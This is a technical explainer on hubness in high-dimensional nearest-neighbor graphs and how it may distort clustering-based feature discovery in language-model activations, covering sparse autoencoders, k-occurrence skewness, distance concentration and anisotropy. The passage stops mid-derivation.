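# Hubs in language-model activations and their effect on finding features through nearest neighbors

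## What are hubs, and how are nearest neighbors used to find features in a language model?

A hub is a data point that is among the nearest neighbors of very many others. Hubs are rare in two or three dimensions but common in data with many dimensions, where a few points slightly nearer the center than the rest become neighbors of many others. Engineers had found hubs in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification before Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović traced them to a general property of high-dimensional data in *Hubs in Space* (2010).

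A hub may have little in common with the points that list it as a neighbor. In a music catalog, a hub is a song that the software recommends to listeners of almost anything. The same problem could arise in language models because their internal states are also points in a high-dimensional space, and some researchers group those states by similarity to learn what a model represents. If a few states are close to all the others, some of the groups may not correspond to anything in the model.

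### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer reads from a running vector called the residual stream and adds its result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

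A person can learn very little from any single number in an activation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally, often as directions in the space of activations. A feature might be as narrow as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or as broad as sarcasm. According to a widely held hypothesis, a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles to each other. If so, an activation is a mixture of many features. Two activations can be close together because they share one strong feature or many weak ones, and we can't tell which from the distance alone.

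A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how strongly that feature fires, and *b* is a constant vector. The strengths are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one token, because training penalizes their total as well as the reconstruction error. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle-layer residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features fired on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Up to 35% was left unexplained, which is one reason to examine activations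 by other means too.

### Why search by similarity

An investigator who knows which property to look for can collect texts with and without it and compare the activations. This does not work for a property that nobody has thought of. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) points out that most existing methods assume a known feature, whereas users often begin with only a broad question and thousands of candidate features per layer. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), a study of models' reasoning steps, argues similarly that clustering can find patterns without assumptions about what they are.

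To find features, researchers collect many activations, group the similar ones, and read the texts that produced them to see what each group shares. If the algorithm groups passages in which a speaker hides something, without being told to look for concealment, the model may well represent concealment. But the algorithm might also have grouped the passages because they are all dialogue.

Other unsupervised methods include SAEs and the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), in which one model turns an activation into a text description and a second model rebuilds the activation from the text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved away from its older aim of decomposing whole models into components, and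 toward work that can help safety within about 18 months. Grouping is still used as a step inside other methods. To improve a technique for reading concepts out of intermediate layers, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, cluster the activations at each layer and then largely discard the clusters that give poor readouts, so bad clustering would lead them to discard the wrong data.

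### The pipeline

Researchers first choose which texts, tokens and layer to use. Templeton and colleagues picked the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. Researchers can treat every token's activation as a separate point, keep only the last token's activation from each text, or average the activations over a sentence or prompt. Averaging blurs what happened at any single word. The last token's activation carries a lot of information about what should come next.

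The next step is preprocessing, which commonly includes scaling all vectors to the same length, subtracting the dataset's mean vector (centering), taking logarithms where a few values are much larger than the rest, and using principal component analysis to keep only the main directions of variation. Any of these operations can change which points count as neighbors. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando normalize each prompt's vector, take logarithms and keep at most 200 components.

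The investigator then chooses how to measure closeness, usually by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, and it ranks neighbors exactly as Euclidean distance does when all vectors have length one. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the weights that read and write it, would not change the model's behavior. Rotation does not change either measure, so both are at least reasonable choices. But the investigator is the one choosing, and Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) stress in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* that a language model does not compare its own states by Euclidean distance when it predicts text.

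After choosing a distance measure, one can build a k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) graph, which links each point to the *k* points closest to it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando typically try values of *k* between 10 and 25, with 15 as their default. One can also partition the points directly, without a graph, for instance with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a fixed number of centers. A third option is to link every pair of points closer together than some fixed radius. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur in these fixed-radius graphs, where nearness is always mutual. However, a point in a sparse region may have no links.

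A community-detection algorithm splits a graph into groups that have more links inside them than expected by chance. Leiden is a common choice. It has a resolution setting, and higher values give more and smaller groups, so the number of groups depends on the chosen setting as well as on the graph.

Next, a person or a language model reads the members of a group and proposes a label for what they have in common, often with help from a statistical test for which SAE features fire more strongly inside the group than outside it. The last step is to test the label, first on new texts and then, ideally, by adding or subtracting the candidate direction while the model runs and checking whether the output changes as expected from the label.

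Hubs enter through the neighbor lists and affect every later step. The labeling step is a weak safeguard, since a capable reader can find a theme in almost any set of texts. The pipeline also sometimes relies on more assumptions than its motivation suggests. For example, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando still need prompts that someone has already sorted into labeled groups, and they leave fully unsupervised discovery to future work.

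### What the points are

The same pipeline can run on different kinds of objects, and a result about hubs in one kind may not hold for the others.

The points may be activations, one for each token, sentence or prompt, so that a group of points is a group of texts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando instead represent each prompt by the strengths of its SAE features, which gives a vector that is much longer than the raw activation and mostly zeros.

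The points may instead be the SAE's feature directions, the vectors *d*ᵢ in the formula above. Templeton and colleagues look up a direction's nearest neighbors to find related features. Such a point has no text attached, only a feature and whatever makes it fire. One can also relate features without using their directions. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) records whether each feature fires on each sample, then computes the mutual information between features (how much knowing about one tells about another), scaled by how variable each one is. It keeps the top 1% of pairs as links, runs Leiden on the resulting graph, and drops groups of fewer than four features, which leaves 814 clusters. Unlike in a kNN graph, where every feature gets *k* links, a feature here gets only the links that clear the threshold, and it may have none.

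Finally, the points may be vocabulary vectors, which are the rows of the model's unembedding matrix. There is one for each token the model can produce, and the model predicts the next token by comparing the current context's vector with all of them. Nielsen and colleagues distinguish this comparison, which the model itself performs, from comparisons between contexts or between vocabulary vectors, which only researchers perform.

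### Counting neighbors

The standard measure of a point's popularity is its k-occurrence, *N*ₖ(*x*), which is the number of other points that have *x* among their *k* nearest neighbors. This is the number of incoming links to *x* in the kNN graph. Every point in the graph has exactly *k* outgoing links, but the number of incoming links can vary.

Six points in a plane are enough to show this. Take *k* = 1, so that each point names only its single nearest neighbor.

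| Point | Position | Nearest neighbor | Distance | *N*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B | 2 | 4 |
| B | (2, 0) | A | 2 | 2 |
| C | (0, 3) | A | 3 | 0 |
| D | (−3, 0) | A | 3 | 0 |
| E | (0, −3) | A | 3 | 0 |
| F | (6, 0) | B | 4 | 0 |

The last column shows how often each letter appears in the column of nearest neighbors. A appears four times, B twice and the rest never. Only A and B are each other's nearest neighbors. C's nearest neighbor is A, for example, but A's is B.

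The six counts add up to 6, so their average is 1, and this is no accident of the layout. With *n* points there are *n* lists of *k* entries each, and every entry adds one to exactly one point's count. The total is always *kn* and the average always *k*. A place that a hub takes in some list is therefore a place that another point loses. (The rule assumes that the same points make the lists and appear on them. If *n* contexts each pick *k* neighbors from a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the average count for a token is *kn*/*v*.)

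A hub is a point whose k-occurrence is far above *k*. The cutoff is a convention. Nielsen and colleagues set *k* = 10 and count a point as a hub if *N*₁₀ is at least 100, ten times the average. An antihub is a point that appears in no other point's list, or almost none. The antihub share is the fraction of points with *N*ₖ = 0. In the example, C, D, E and F are antihubs, and the antihub share is four out of six.

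For a whole dataset, the usual summary of hubness is the skewness of the k-occurrences:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. Cubing the deviations gives great weight to a few very large counts. If the counts spread evenly to both sides of the mean, the skewness is zero, and a long tail of popular points makes it positive. In the example the deviations from the mean are 3, 1 and four times −1, which gives a skewness of about 1.12. It pays to report the antihub share as well, because skewness responds mostly to the extreme hubs and can say little about how many points have dropped out of everyone's lists.

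In the plane, ties aside, a point can be the nearest neighbor of at most five others, because two points that share a nearest neighbor must lie at least 60 degrees apart as seen from it. This limit is much higher in spaces with many dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues drew 10,000 points uniformly at random from a cube and computed *N*₅ with Euclidean distance. The skewness of *N*₅ was 0.121 in 3 dimensions, 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100. For points from a normal distribution, it reached 19.210 in 100 dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues regard a value of 3 as already high. The random points have no clusters or other structure, so these figures give a sense of the scale but cannot replace measurements on activations.

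High skewness also doesn't necessarily indicate a problem. Some points may appear in many nearest-neighbor lists because they really do resemble many others. A nuisance hub appears in many lists because of the geometry of distances rather than real similarity. Counting how often a point appears isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

### Spurious groups and dominant groups

Hubs could mislead a search for features in two ways. The first is by creating a spurious group, whose members are linked only by geometry. The six points show how one can form. If we ignore the direction of the links, all six are connected, although D and F are 9 units apart and neither is the other's neighbor. They are connected because A is D's neighbor, B is F's neighbor, and A and B are each other's neighbors. If A were a nuisance hub in a set of activations, D and F might share no property that the rest of the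 data lacked, in which case any label for the group would be made up.

A different failure is a dominant group, whose members share common content such as the language, topic or format of the text. This content crowds out the rarer property the investigator hoped to find. Suppose that a dataset holds 12 activations in which the model represents some unusual intention, and that *k* is 15. Each of the 12 has only 11 others like it, so at least four of its links must go to activations without that intention, even if the distance works perfectly. If there are hubs, they are likely candidates for those links. Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer (2019), in *scikit-hubness*, a software package for measuring and reducing hubness, note that hubs can spread their information too widely through a neighbor graph, while the information of antihubs is depleted. An antihub still has its own *k* links to other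 activations, so it stays in the graph but is grouped by its neighbors' content.

The two errors need different checks. A spurious group should fail a test of whether its label predicts anything about new texts. A dominant group will pass that test because its label is true, but the rare feature will stay hidden inside it. Dominant groups can also form without hubs, because common content accounts for most of the distance between activations, so finding one is weak evidence of hubness.

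Nielsen and colleagues found nuisance hubs when they compared language models' context vectors with one another, and also when they compared vocabulary vectors with one another. Such hubs may also create spurious or dominant groups among middle-layer activations. This is a plausible inference from how neighbor graphs work, but there is little direct evidence on it so far.

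## Why do hubs appear in high-dimensional data?

Hubs appear when some points are slightly closer than others to the center of the data, and the data have so many dimensions that this small difference often determines which points are nearest. The evidence comes from theory, simulations and ordinary datasets such as gene measurements and movie reviews. None of it comes from language-model activations, so researchers can use it to choose which properties of activations to check, but not to determine whether activations have hubs.

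### Distance concentration

In high-dimensional data, the distances between points tend to differ little relative to their size. In standard normal data, for example, every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance between two such points is a sum of *d* terms, one for each dimension, with mean 2*d* and standard deviation √(8*d*). The mean therefore grows much faster than the standard deviation. The two are equal in 2 dimensions, but in 1,000 dimensions the standard deviation is less than 5% of the mean.

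Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for this effect. Let *D*<sub>d</sub> be the distance in *d* dimensions from a random query (the point whose neighbors we want) to a random data point. Suppose that for some positive power *p*,

$$\lim_{d\to\infty} \mathrm{Var}\left(\frac{D_d^{\,p}}{\mathbb{E}[D_d^{\,p}]}\right) = 0$$

Let the relative variance of a quantity be its variance divided by its squared mean. If the relative variance of the distances, raised to some power *p*, goes to 0 as the dimension *d* grows, then the ratio of the farthest distance to the nearest converges to 1 for a fixed number of data points. This is because each distance raised to the power *p*, divided by its mean, has an expected value of 1 and a variance that goes to 0, so it converges to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, the largest and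 smallest of these values also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. Standard normal data meet the condition because, with *p* = 2, the relative variance is 8*d*/(2*d*)², or 2/*d*.

Durrant and Kabán (2009), in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*, proved the converse, that the relative variance must approach zero if the farthest and nearest distances become indistinguishable. The relative variance is therefore the right quantity to check. If it stays well above zero, nearest neighbors can remain meaningful in any number of dimensions.

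In a simulation by Beyer and colleagues with a million uniformly distributed points, the farthest point was about ten million times as far from the query as the nearest in one dimension, but only four times as far in 20. Correlations between the coordinates made little difference. But when the points varied in only two independent directions, this ratio stayed about as high as in two dimensions, regardless of the number of coordinates. Distances also remain informative in clustered data, where a query inside a cluster is still clearly closer to that cluster than to the rest of the data, although the order of the points within the cluster may mean little.

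Real data often keep more contrast than random points do. Beyer and colleagues also examined about 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers. For 85% of their queries, more than half of the images were over three times as far away as the nearest neighbor. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting and Zhu, 2021) notes that nearest-neighbor classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions, which would be impossible if concentration were complete. One possible explanation is that many datasets have a low intrinsic dimension.

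Concentration alone does not produce hubs, which require the same points to be among the nearest neighbors of many different queries. If all distances were nearly equal and their order were random and independent for each query, every point would appear in about *k* neighbor lists, with only ordinary random variation.

### The advantage of being near the mean

Some points do come out ahead again and again because they are close to the mean of the data. Let *c* be the mean and *p* any point. Averaging over all points *q* in the dataset gives

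$$\overline{\lVert q-p\rVert^2} = \lVert p-c\rVert^2 + \overline{\lVert q-c\rVert^2}$$

The last term is the same for every *p*, so a point closer to the mean has a smaller average squared distance to the whole dataset. Radovanović and colleagues called this tendency spatial centrality and analyzed it for normally distributed data. Hara, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) proved in *Flattening the Density Gradient for Eliminating Spatial Centrality to Reduce Hubness* that it holds for any distribution.

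A central point is fairly close to everything even in a plane, but it doesn't become a strong hub there. With 10,000 points in a few dimensions, a query's nearest neighbors are right beside it, so a central point is among the nearest only for the queries around it. In many dimensions, no point is right beside the query. Among 10,000 standard normal points in 1,000 dimensions, two points are typically about 44.7 apart, and even a query's ten nearest neighbors are about 42 away. When distances differ this little, a point that is slightly closer to every query can be among the nearest neighbors of a great many of them.

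In their main theorem, Radovanović and colleagues compare two points from standard normal data in *d* dimensions, one at the expected distance from the mean and one two standard deviations closer. They prove that, beyond some dimension, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps increasing with *d*, so the closer point's advantage grows. The gap rises from about 0.6 in three dimensions toward a limit of 1. The standard deviation of the distances from a typical point settles at about 0.87, so the gap eventually exceeds the ordinary variation in distance.

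This theorem is about average distances and does not give the distribution of *N*ₖ, which Radovanović and colleagues left to future work. In *On the Behavior of Intrinsically High-Dimensional Spaces*, Angiulli (2018) later derived both a formula for a point's k-occurrences in high dimensions and their limiting distribution.

### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. Take *n* = 10,000 standard normal points in a high dimension *d*, with *k* = 10. The mean is close to the origin, so |*p*|² is the squared distance of *p* from the mean. Across points, it averages *d* with a standard deviation of √(2*d*). The squared distance from a query *q* to *p* is

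$$\lVert q-p\rVert^2 = \lVert q\rVert^2 + \lVert p\rVert^2 - 2\,q\cdot p$$

The term |*q*|² is the same for all candidates and cannot affect their order. For a given query, the rest has mean *d* and variance 6*d*, of which 2*d* comes from |*p*|² and about 4*d* from −2*q*·*p*. Its standard deviation is thus 2.45√*d*. The query's list takes the lowest 10 of 10,000 values, or 0.1%, and the lowest 0.1% of a normal distribution begins 3.09 standard deviations below the mean. Multiplying 3.09 by 2.45 gives 7.57, so *p* is in the list roughly when

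$$-2\,q\cdot p \;<\; d - \lVert p\rVert^2 - 7.57\sqrt{d}$$

If *p* is fixed and the query varies, the left side is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2√*d*. For a point of typical length, |*p*|² = *d*, so the left side must fall below −7.57√*d*, which is 3.78 standard deviations below its mean. The probability of this is about 0.000077, so the point appears in about 0.8 of 10,000 lists. If |*p*|² is two standard deviations below its mean, the right side rises by 2.83√*d*, and the left side has to be only 2.37 standard deviations below its mean. This happens for 0.89% of queries, so the point appears in about 89 lists.

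| Squared length of *p* | Standard deviations needed | Expected *N*₁₀ |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation high | 4.49 | 0.04 |
| Typical | 3.78 | 0.8 |
| One standard deviation low | 3.08 | 10 |
| Two standard deviations low | 2.37 | 89 |
| Three standard deviations low | 1.66 | 480 |

The average is still 10, as it must be. About 2.3% of the points are at least two standard deviations low, and they fill nearly half of the places in the lists. Nearly half of the points appear in no list.

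These hubs are still far from the center. In 1,000 dimensions, a point with an expected count of 89 is 30.2 from the mean, less than 5% closer than a typical point, which is 31.6 away. These hubs are also all nuisance hubs, because every coordinate is an independent random number and no point has anything in common with the points whose neighbor lists include it.

Dataset size also matters. With 1,000 points instead of 10,000, a list of ten covers 1% of the data rather than 0.1%, and the expected count would be 2.2 for a typical point and 76 for one two standard deviations low. Hubs become more extreme as the lists get shorter relative to the dataset, as long as the dimension is high enough for these approximations to hold.

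### Simulations and a limit theorem

The earlier simulations of random points are consistent with this account. Radovanović and colleagues also computed the rank correlation between the points' counts and their distances from the mean.

| Dimensions | Uniform data: skewness of *N*₅ | Uniform data: correlation | Normal data: skewness of *N*₅ | Normal data: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
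| 20 | 1.54 | −0.80 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | −0.87 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, distance from the mean says almost nothing about which points are popular. By 20 dimensions, it predicts popularity well.

A theorem that Newman and Rinott published in 1985, and that Radovanović and colleagues reinterpret, helps to explain why normal data have so much more skewness than uniform data. It assumes that all coordinates are independent and have the same distribution. For Euclidean distance, the crucial quantity is

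$$\beta = \mathrm{Corr}\left((X-Y)^2,\,(X-Z)^2\right)$$

where *X*, *Y* and *Z* are independent draws of a single coordinate. It measures how far two squared distances rise and fall together because they share an endpoint. If β is zero, no position is special, and *N*₁ approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which has no hubs. If β is positive, *N*₁ converges to zero for almost every point while its variance goes to infinity. In other words, nearly all points become antihubs and a tiny fraction become enormous hubs. β works out to 1/4 for normal coordinates and 1/7 for uniform ones, because points from a cube differ less in their distance from the center.

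The theorem lets the dimension go to infinity first and the number of points second. Hubs disappear when the limits are taken in the reverse order, so a sufficiently large dataset of fixed dimension should have none. Hubs are already clear in simulations with 10,000 points in 20 dimensions, which suggests that these results matter in practice, although some of the statisticians who worked on them doubted this because convergence seemed slow. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not determine how millions of activations with thousands of dimensions would behave.

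### Intrinsic dimension in real data

The coordinates of real data usually depend on one another, so the data can vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates. Radovanović and colleagues measured the skewness of *N*₁₀ in 50 real datasets. Skewness had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. One dataset of ovarian samples has 15,154 measurements per sample, but an estimated intrinsic dimension of under 10 and a skewness of only 0.76.

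In a more direct test, they shuffled the values within every column of each dataset, which preserves the distribution of each measurement but removes the dependence between measurements. This raises the intrinsic dimension to the full number of columns. Skewness rose considerably in the great majority of the high-dimensional datasets. It went from 0.76 to 3.77 for the ovarian samples, and from 0.83 to 5.49 for a set of handwritten digits with 216 measurements each.

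Intrinsic dimension is only part of the explanation. A collection of movie reviews had the highest skewness of the 50, at 8.80, with an estimated intrinsic dimension of 55. A collection of newsgroup posts had a skewness of just 1.98, despite an estimated dimension above 3,000. An estimate that high from about 2,000 posts may be unreliable, but the comparison still shows that one cannot predict the strength of hubs from a dimension estimate alone.

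Real data also tend to form clusters, each with its own center. For the handwritten digits, a point's count had a correlation of only −0.11 with its distance from the overall mean, but −0.69 with its distance from the nearest cluster center. Radovanović and colleagues chose the number of clusters that made the second correlation strongest, which exaggerates the difference somewhat, but the pattern was common across the datasets. Subtracting a single mean, or measuring distance from it, may therefore miss hubs that are central only within their own cluster.

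If hubs depend on intrinsic dimension, removing redundant coordinates should barely affect them. Radovanović and colleagues tested this with principal component analysis and two other methods, one that tries to preserve the original distances and one that finds independent components. On three real datasets, skewness stayed roughly constant until only a small percentage of the dimensions remained, then fell suddenly. They interpret the drop as a sign that the reduced data have fewer dimensions than the original data's intrinsic dimension. Below that dimension, the reduction also discards information about which points are similar. In random uniform data, where no coordinate is redundant, skewness fell steadily from the start.

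Two further methods, isomap and diffusion maps, replace the original distances with distances computed through a neighbor graph. They generally lowered skewness but usually did not remove it.

The pipeline for finding features often includes principal component analysis. If activations behave like these three small datasets, which are unrelated to language models, that step would reduce hubness substantially only by cutting the number of dimensions below the activations' intrinsic dimension. It might then remove the rare feature that the investigator was looking for. The number of coordinates in an activation vector is a poor guide to how strong the hubs will be.

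### Data and graphs without hubs

Radovanović and colleagues found one clear exception in their simulations, cosine distance on normal data centered at the origin. Only length makes one point in these data more central than another, and cosine distance does not depend on length. In the worked example, giving every point the same length would make every expected count exactly 10. For the same reason, points spread evenly over the surface of a sphere have no hubs.

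The exception is narrow. Points from a cube with coordinates between 0 and 1 all lie on the same side of the origin, so some directions are more central than others, and hubs appear under cosine distance too. Activations often have a similar shared offset. The movie-review dataset, which had the highest skewness of the 50 datasets, was compared using cosine distance.

Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, are more optimistic about cosine distance. They counted how often a graph-based search algorithm visited each point while looking for neighbors. The visits became more unequal as the dimension rose on datasets that use Euclidean distance, but were not dramatically skewed on datasets that use cosine distance, even at 1,024 or 1,536 dimensions. They attribute this to cosine distance being generally resistant to hubs, which is a broader claim than the centered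 normal case supports. The counts also depend on the search algorithm and on which datasets use which distance, so they are only indirect evidence about k-occurrences.

A Poisson process is another exception. It scatters points at a constant average density through infinite space, where no position is more central than any other. *N*ₖ approaches a Poisson distribution with mean *k*, even in very high dimensions. The same holds in a space whose opposite edges are joined.

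Boundaries change this. Radovanović and colleagues consider a point of a Poisson process inside a cube and prove that, as the dimension grows, its nearest neighbor almost certainly lies outside the cube. If we keep only the points inside, nearly every point loses its nearest neighbor, and central points are more likely to replace it. Their earlier paper, *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2009), confirmed by simulation that skewness emerges once a Poisson process has boundaries.

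The third exception is the fixed-radius graph. It doesn't force each point to choose a set number of neighbors, but central points can still have many more links than others. In the worked example, if we choose the radius so that points have 10 links on average, a point of typical length would have about 2, and a point whose squared length is two standard deviations below the mean would have about 79.

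### Does the dimension cause hubs, or does the density?

These exceptions underlie a dispute about whether high dimension really causes hubs. Low, Borgelt and colleagues questioned this in *The Hubness Phenomenon: Fact or Artifact?* (2013). rnndescent's *Hubness*, a guide to software for building neighbor graphs, calls their paper a dissenting view. As Hara and colleagues present the argument, hubs come from high dimension combined with a density gradient, meaning that the data are denser in some regions than in others.

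Hara and colleagues begin with points on a line and draw an arrow from each to its nearest neighbor. If the density is constant, an arrow is equally likely to point either way. If the points come from a normal distribution, the arrows tend to point toward the middle, because more points lie on that side. But a point on a line can receive at most two arrows, so a density gradient alone is not enough to make a hub. The maximum number of arrows a point can receive grows exponentially with the dimension, so in high-dimensional data many arrows can end at the same central point.

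Data spread uniformly through a cube has hubs, even though its density is constant inside the cube. Hara and colleagues argue that this is consistent with this account, because the density drops abruptly to zero at the cube's faces, which is a steep gradient.

They also tested the cause by removing it. They took the squared distance between two points and subtracted both points' squared distances to the mean. Every point then has the same average dissimilarity to the dataset, and for normal data the gradient disappears as well. With 1,000 normal points in 1,000 dimensions, the skewness of *N*₁₀ fell from 2.83 to 0.38, although the number of dimensions had not changed. The same correction failed on a mixture of two normal clusters, as would be expected if each cluster has its own dense center, since the correction uses only the overall mean.

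Radovanović and colleagues describe hubs as lying in regions of low density, which is compatible with a dense center because the two descriptions use different measures. The density of normal data per unit of volume is highest at the mean, but in high dimensions there is so little volume near the mean that hardly any points fall there. Most points lie in a thin shell around it, and hubs are the few on the inner side of the shell. Munyampirwa and colleagues instead cite Low and colleagues for the claim that hubs form at the extremes of a dataset. If that means the points farthest from the mean, the claim conflicts with the correlations of about −0.87 in the simulations.

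The account based on dimension explains why the same type of distribution, uniform or normal, produces stronger hubs as coordinates are added, but it does not by itself explain why a Poisson process produces none in any number of dimensions. The density account explains the Poisson process and the effect of boundaries, but it relies on high dimension to turn a slight pull toward the center into extreme counts. Radovanović and colleagues accept much of this, since they treat boundaries as another way of describing centrality. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to call a boundary effect an artifact. They argue that any finite dataset has boundaries in practice, and this applies to a collection of activations too. The likely strength of its hubs depends on how much the activations vary in their distance from the mean, or from the center of their own cluster, which researchers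 can measure before building a graph.

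## How does the uneven spread of activations change which ones count as neighbors?

Language-model activations are spread unevenly, unlike most of the random data in the previous section. They concentrate in some directions and barely vary in others, a property called anisotropy. Whether this matters for a nearest-neighbor search depends on the kind of unevenness and on the distance measure.

### Three kinds of unevenness

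Activations can all contain the same large vector, called a shared offset, which makes them point in roughly the same direction. Researchers usually measure this with the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen pairs, which is close to 0 when activations are spread evenly around the origin. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that the average was close to 1 for words in the final layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

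A few coordinates can also vary much more than the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, called these rogue dimensions. They split the cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* into one term per coordinate, *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ/(|*u*||*v*|), and averaged each term over 500,000 pairs of Wikipedia tokens. In two late layers of the model XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 contributed about 99% of the average cosine. In older word vectors, which ignore context, no coordinate contributed much more than 10%. Rogue dimensions tend to have a mean far from zero as well as a high variance, so they also contribute to the offset.

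Massive activations, which Mingjie Sun and three co-authors described in 2024, are extreme values on particular tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the finding that single coordinates can be a thousand to a million times larger than typical values, mostly on the first token of a text and on delimiters. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), these values are nearly constant, always occupy the same few coordinates and act as a bias in the model's attention. They do not form in models that have a separate trainable bias for this purpose. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces their start to one layer, after which the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction whatever the text.

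Timkey and van Schijndel noticed that rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position. In most layers of GPT-2, the first tokens of two texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens in other positions.

### Measurements on current models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, ran sentences in ten languages through 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. At the layer where each model's languages overlap most, the average cosine between random tokens ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In most model families, this average rose quickly in the early layers, stayed high through the middle and dropped sharply in the last two layers.

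Two models can have the same average cosine even though their activations are spread very differently. Qwen3-8B and OPT-6.7B both have activations of 4,096 numbers and an average cosine of 0.99, but capturing at least 98% of the variance takes two principal components in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B's activations are therefore spread fairly evenly around a large offset, while nearly all the variance in Qwen3-8B lies in a plane. It may even lie along a line, because two is the smallest number of components the method allows.

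Massive activations can produce such a collapse. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that if the first token's vector has squared length *M* and the other tokens of the text have total squared length *R*, one direction holds at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length. When they deleted what one part of the first layer of Llama 3 8B adds to the first token, that token's vector no longer grew and the collapse did not occur. In ordinary use, that direction's dominance fades in the last layers as the other tokens' vectors catch up in length.

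The same thing can happen when researchers pool tokens from many texts. Suppose that 1 token in 30 is a first token, and that all first tokens share one vector 100 times as long as the other tokens' vectors. A single direction then accounts for more than 99% of the variance, however evenly the other vectors are spread. If the tokens from Qwen3-8B included first tokens, the model's two components may mostly separate first tokens from all the others.

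The choice of tokens also affects the average cosine. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) used only the last token of each of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The average cosine was about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B, and it changed little from layer to layer. An investigator therefore has to measure anisotropy on the tokens and layer being studied.

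Researchers disagree about whether transformers must be anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argued in 2024 that anisotropy is inherent to self-attention, the operation through which each token collects information from others. Machina and Mercer argued the same year that it is not, citing the larger Pythia models as transformers with evenly spread output vectors. Holmström and colleagues mention another possible cause, the Adam optimizer, a standard training algorithm. The Pythia counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all transformers, but anyone who works with middle layers may still face anisotropy, since the average cosine in the hidden layers of Pythia-6.9B is 0.8.

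Activations that are unevenly spread overall can still be evenly spread within a small region. Cai and colleagues found in 2021 that contextual vectors form separate clusters, and that the vectors within a cluster are more evenly spread than the whole set.

### What a shared offset does to neighbors

Adding the same vector to every activation leaves the differences between them unchanged, so a shared offset cannot change Euclidean distances or create or remove Euclidean hubs. Anisotropy and hubness are therefore different properties. Standard normal data in 1,000 dimensions are spread evenly in all directions but still have strong Euclidean hubs. Moving the whole cloud far from the origin raises the average cosine similarity to nearly 1, but every point keeps its Euclidean neighbors.

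Cosine neighbors do change, because cosine measures angles as seen from the origin. For any two vectors *a* and *b*,

$$1-\cos(a,b)=\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}-\frac{b}{\lVert b\rVert}\right\rVert^2$$

Let *a* = *c* + *x* and *b* = *c* + *y*, where *c* is much longer than *x* and *y*. Split *x* into a part along *c* and a part *x*′ perpendicular to *c*, and split *y* in the same way. The part along *c* makes the vector a little longer or shorter, which has almost no effect once we scale the vector to length one. This gives

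$$\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\approx\frac{c}{\lVert c\rVert}+\frac{x'}{\lVert c\rVert}$$

and the same for *b* with *y*′. The terms in *c* cancel when we subtract, which leaves

$$1-\cos(a,b)\approx\frac{\lVert x'-y'\rVert^2}{2\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

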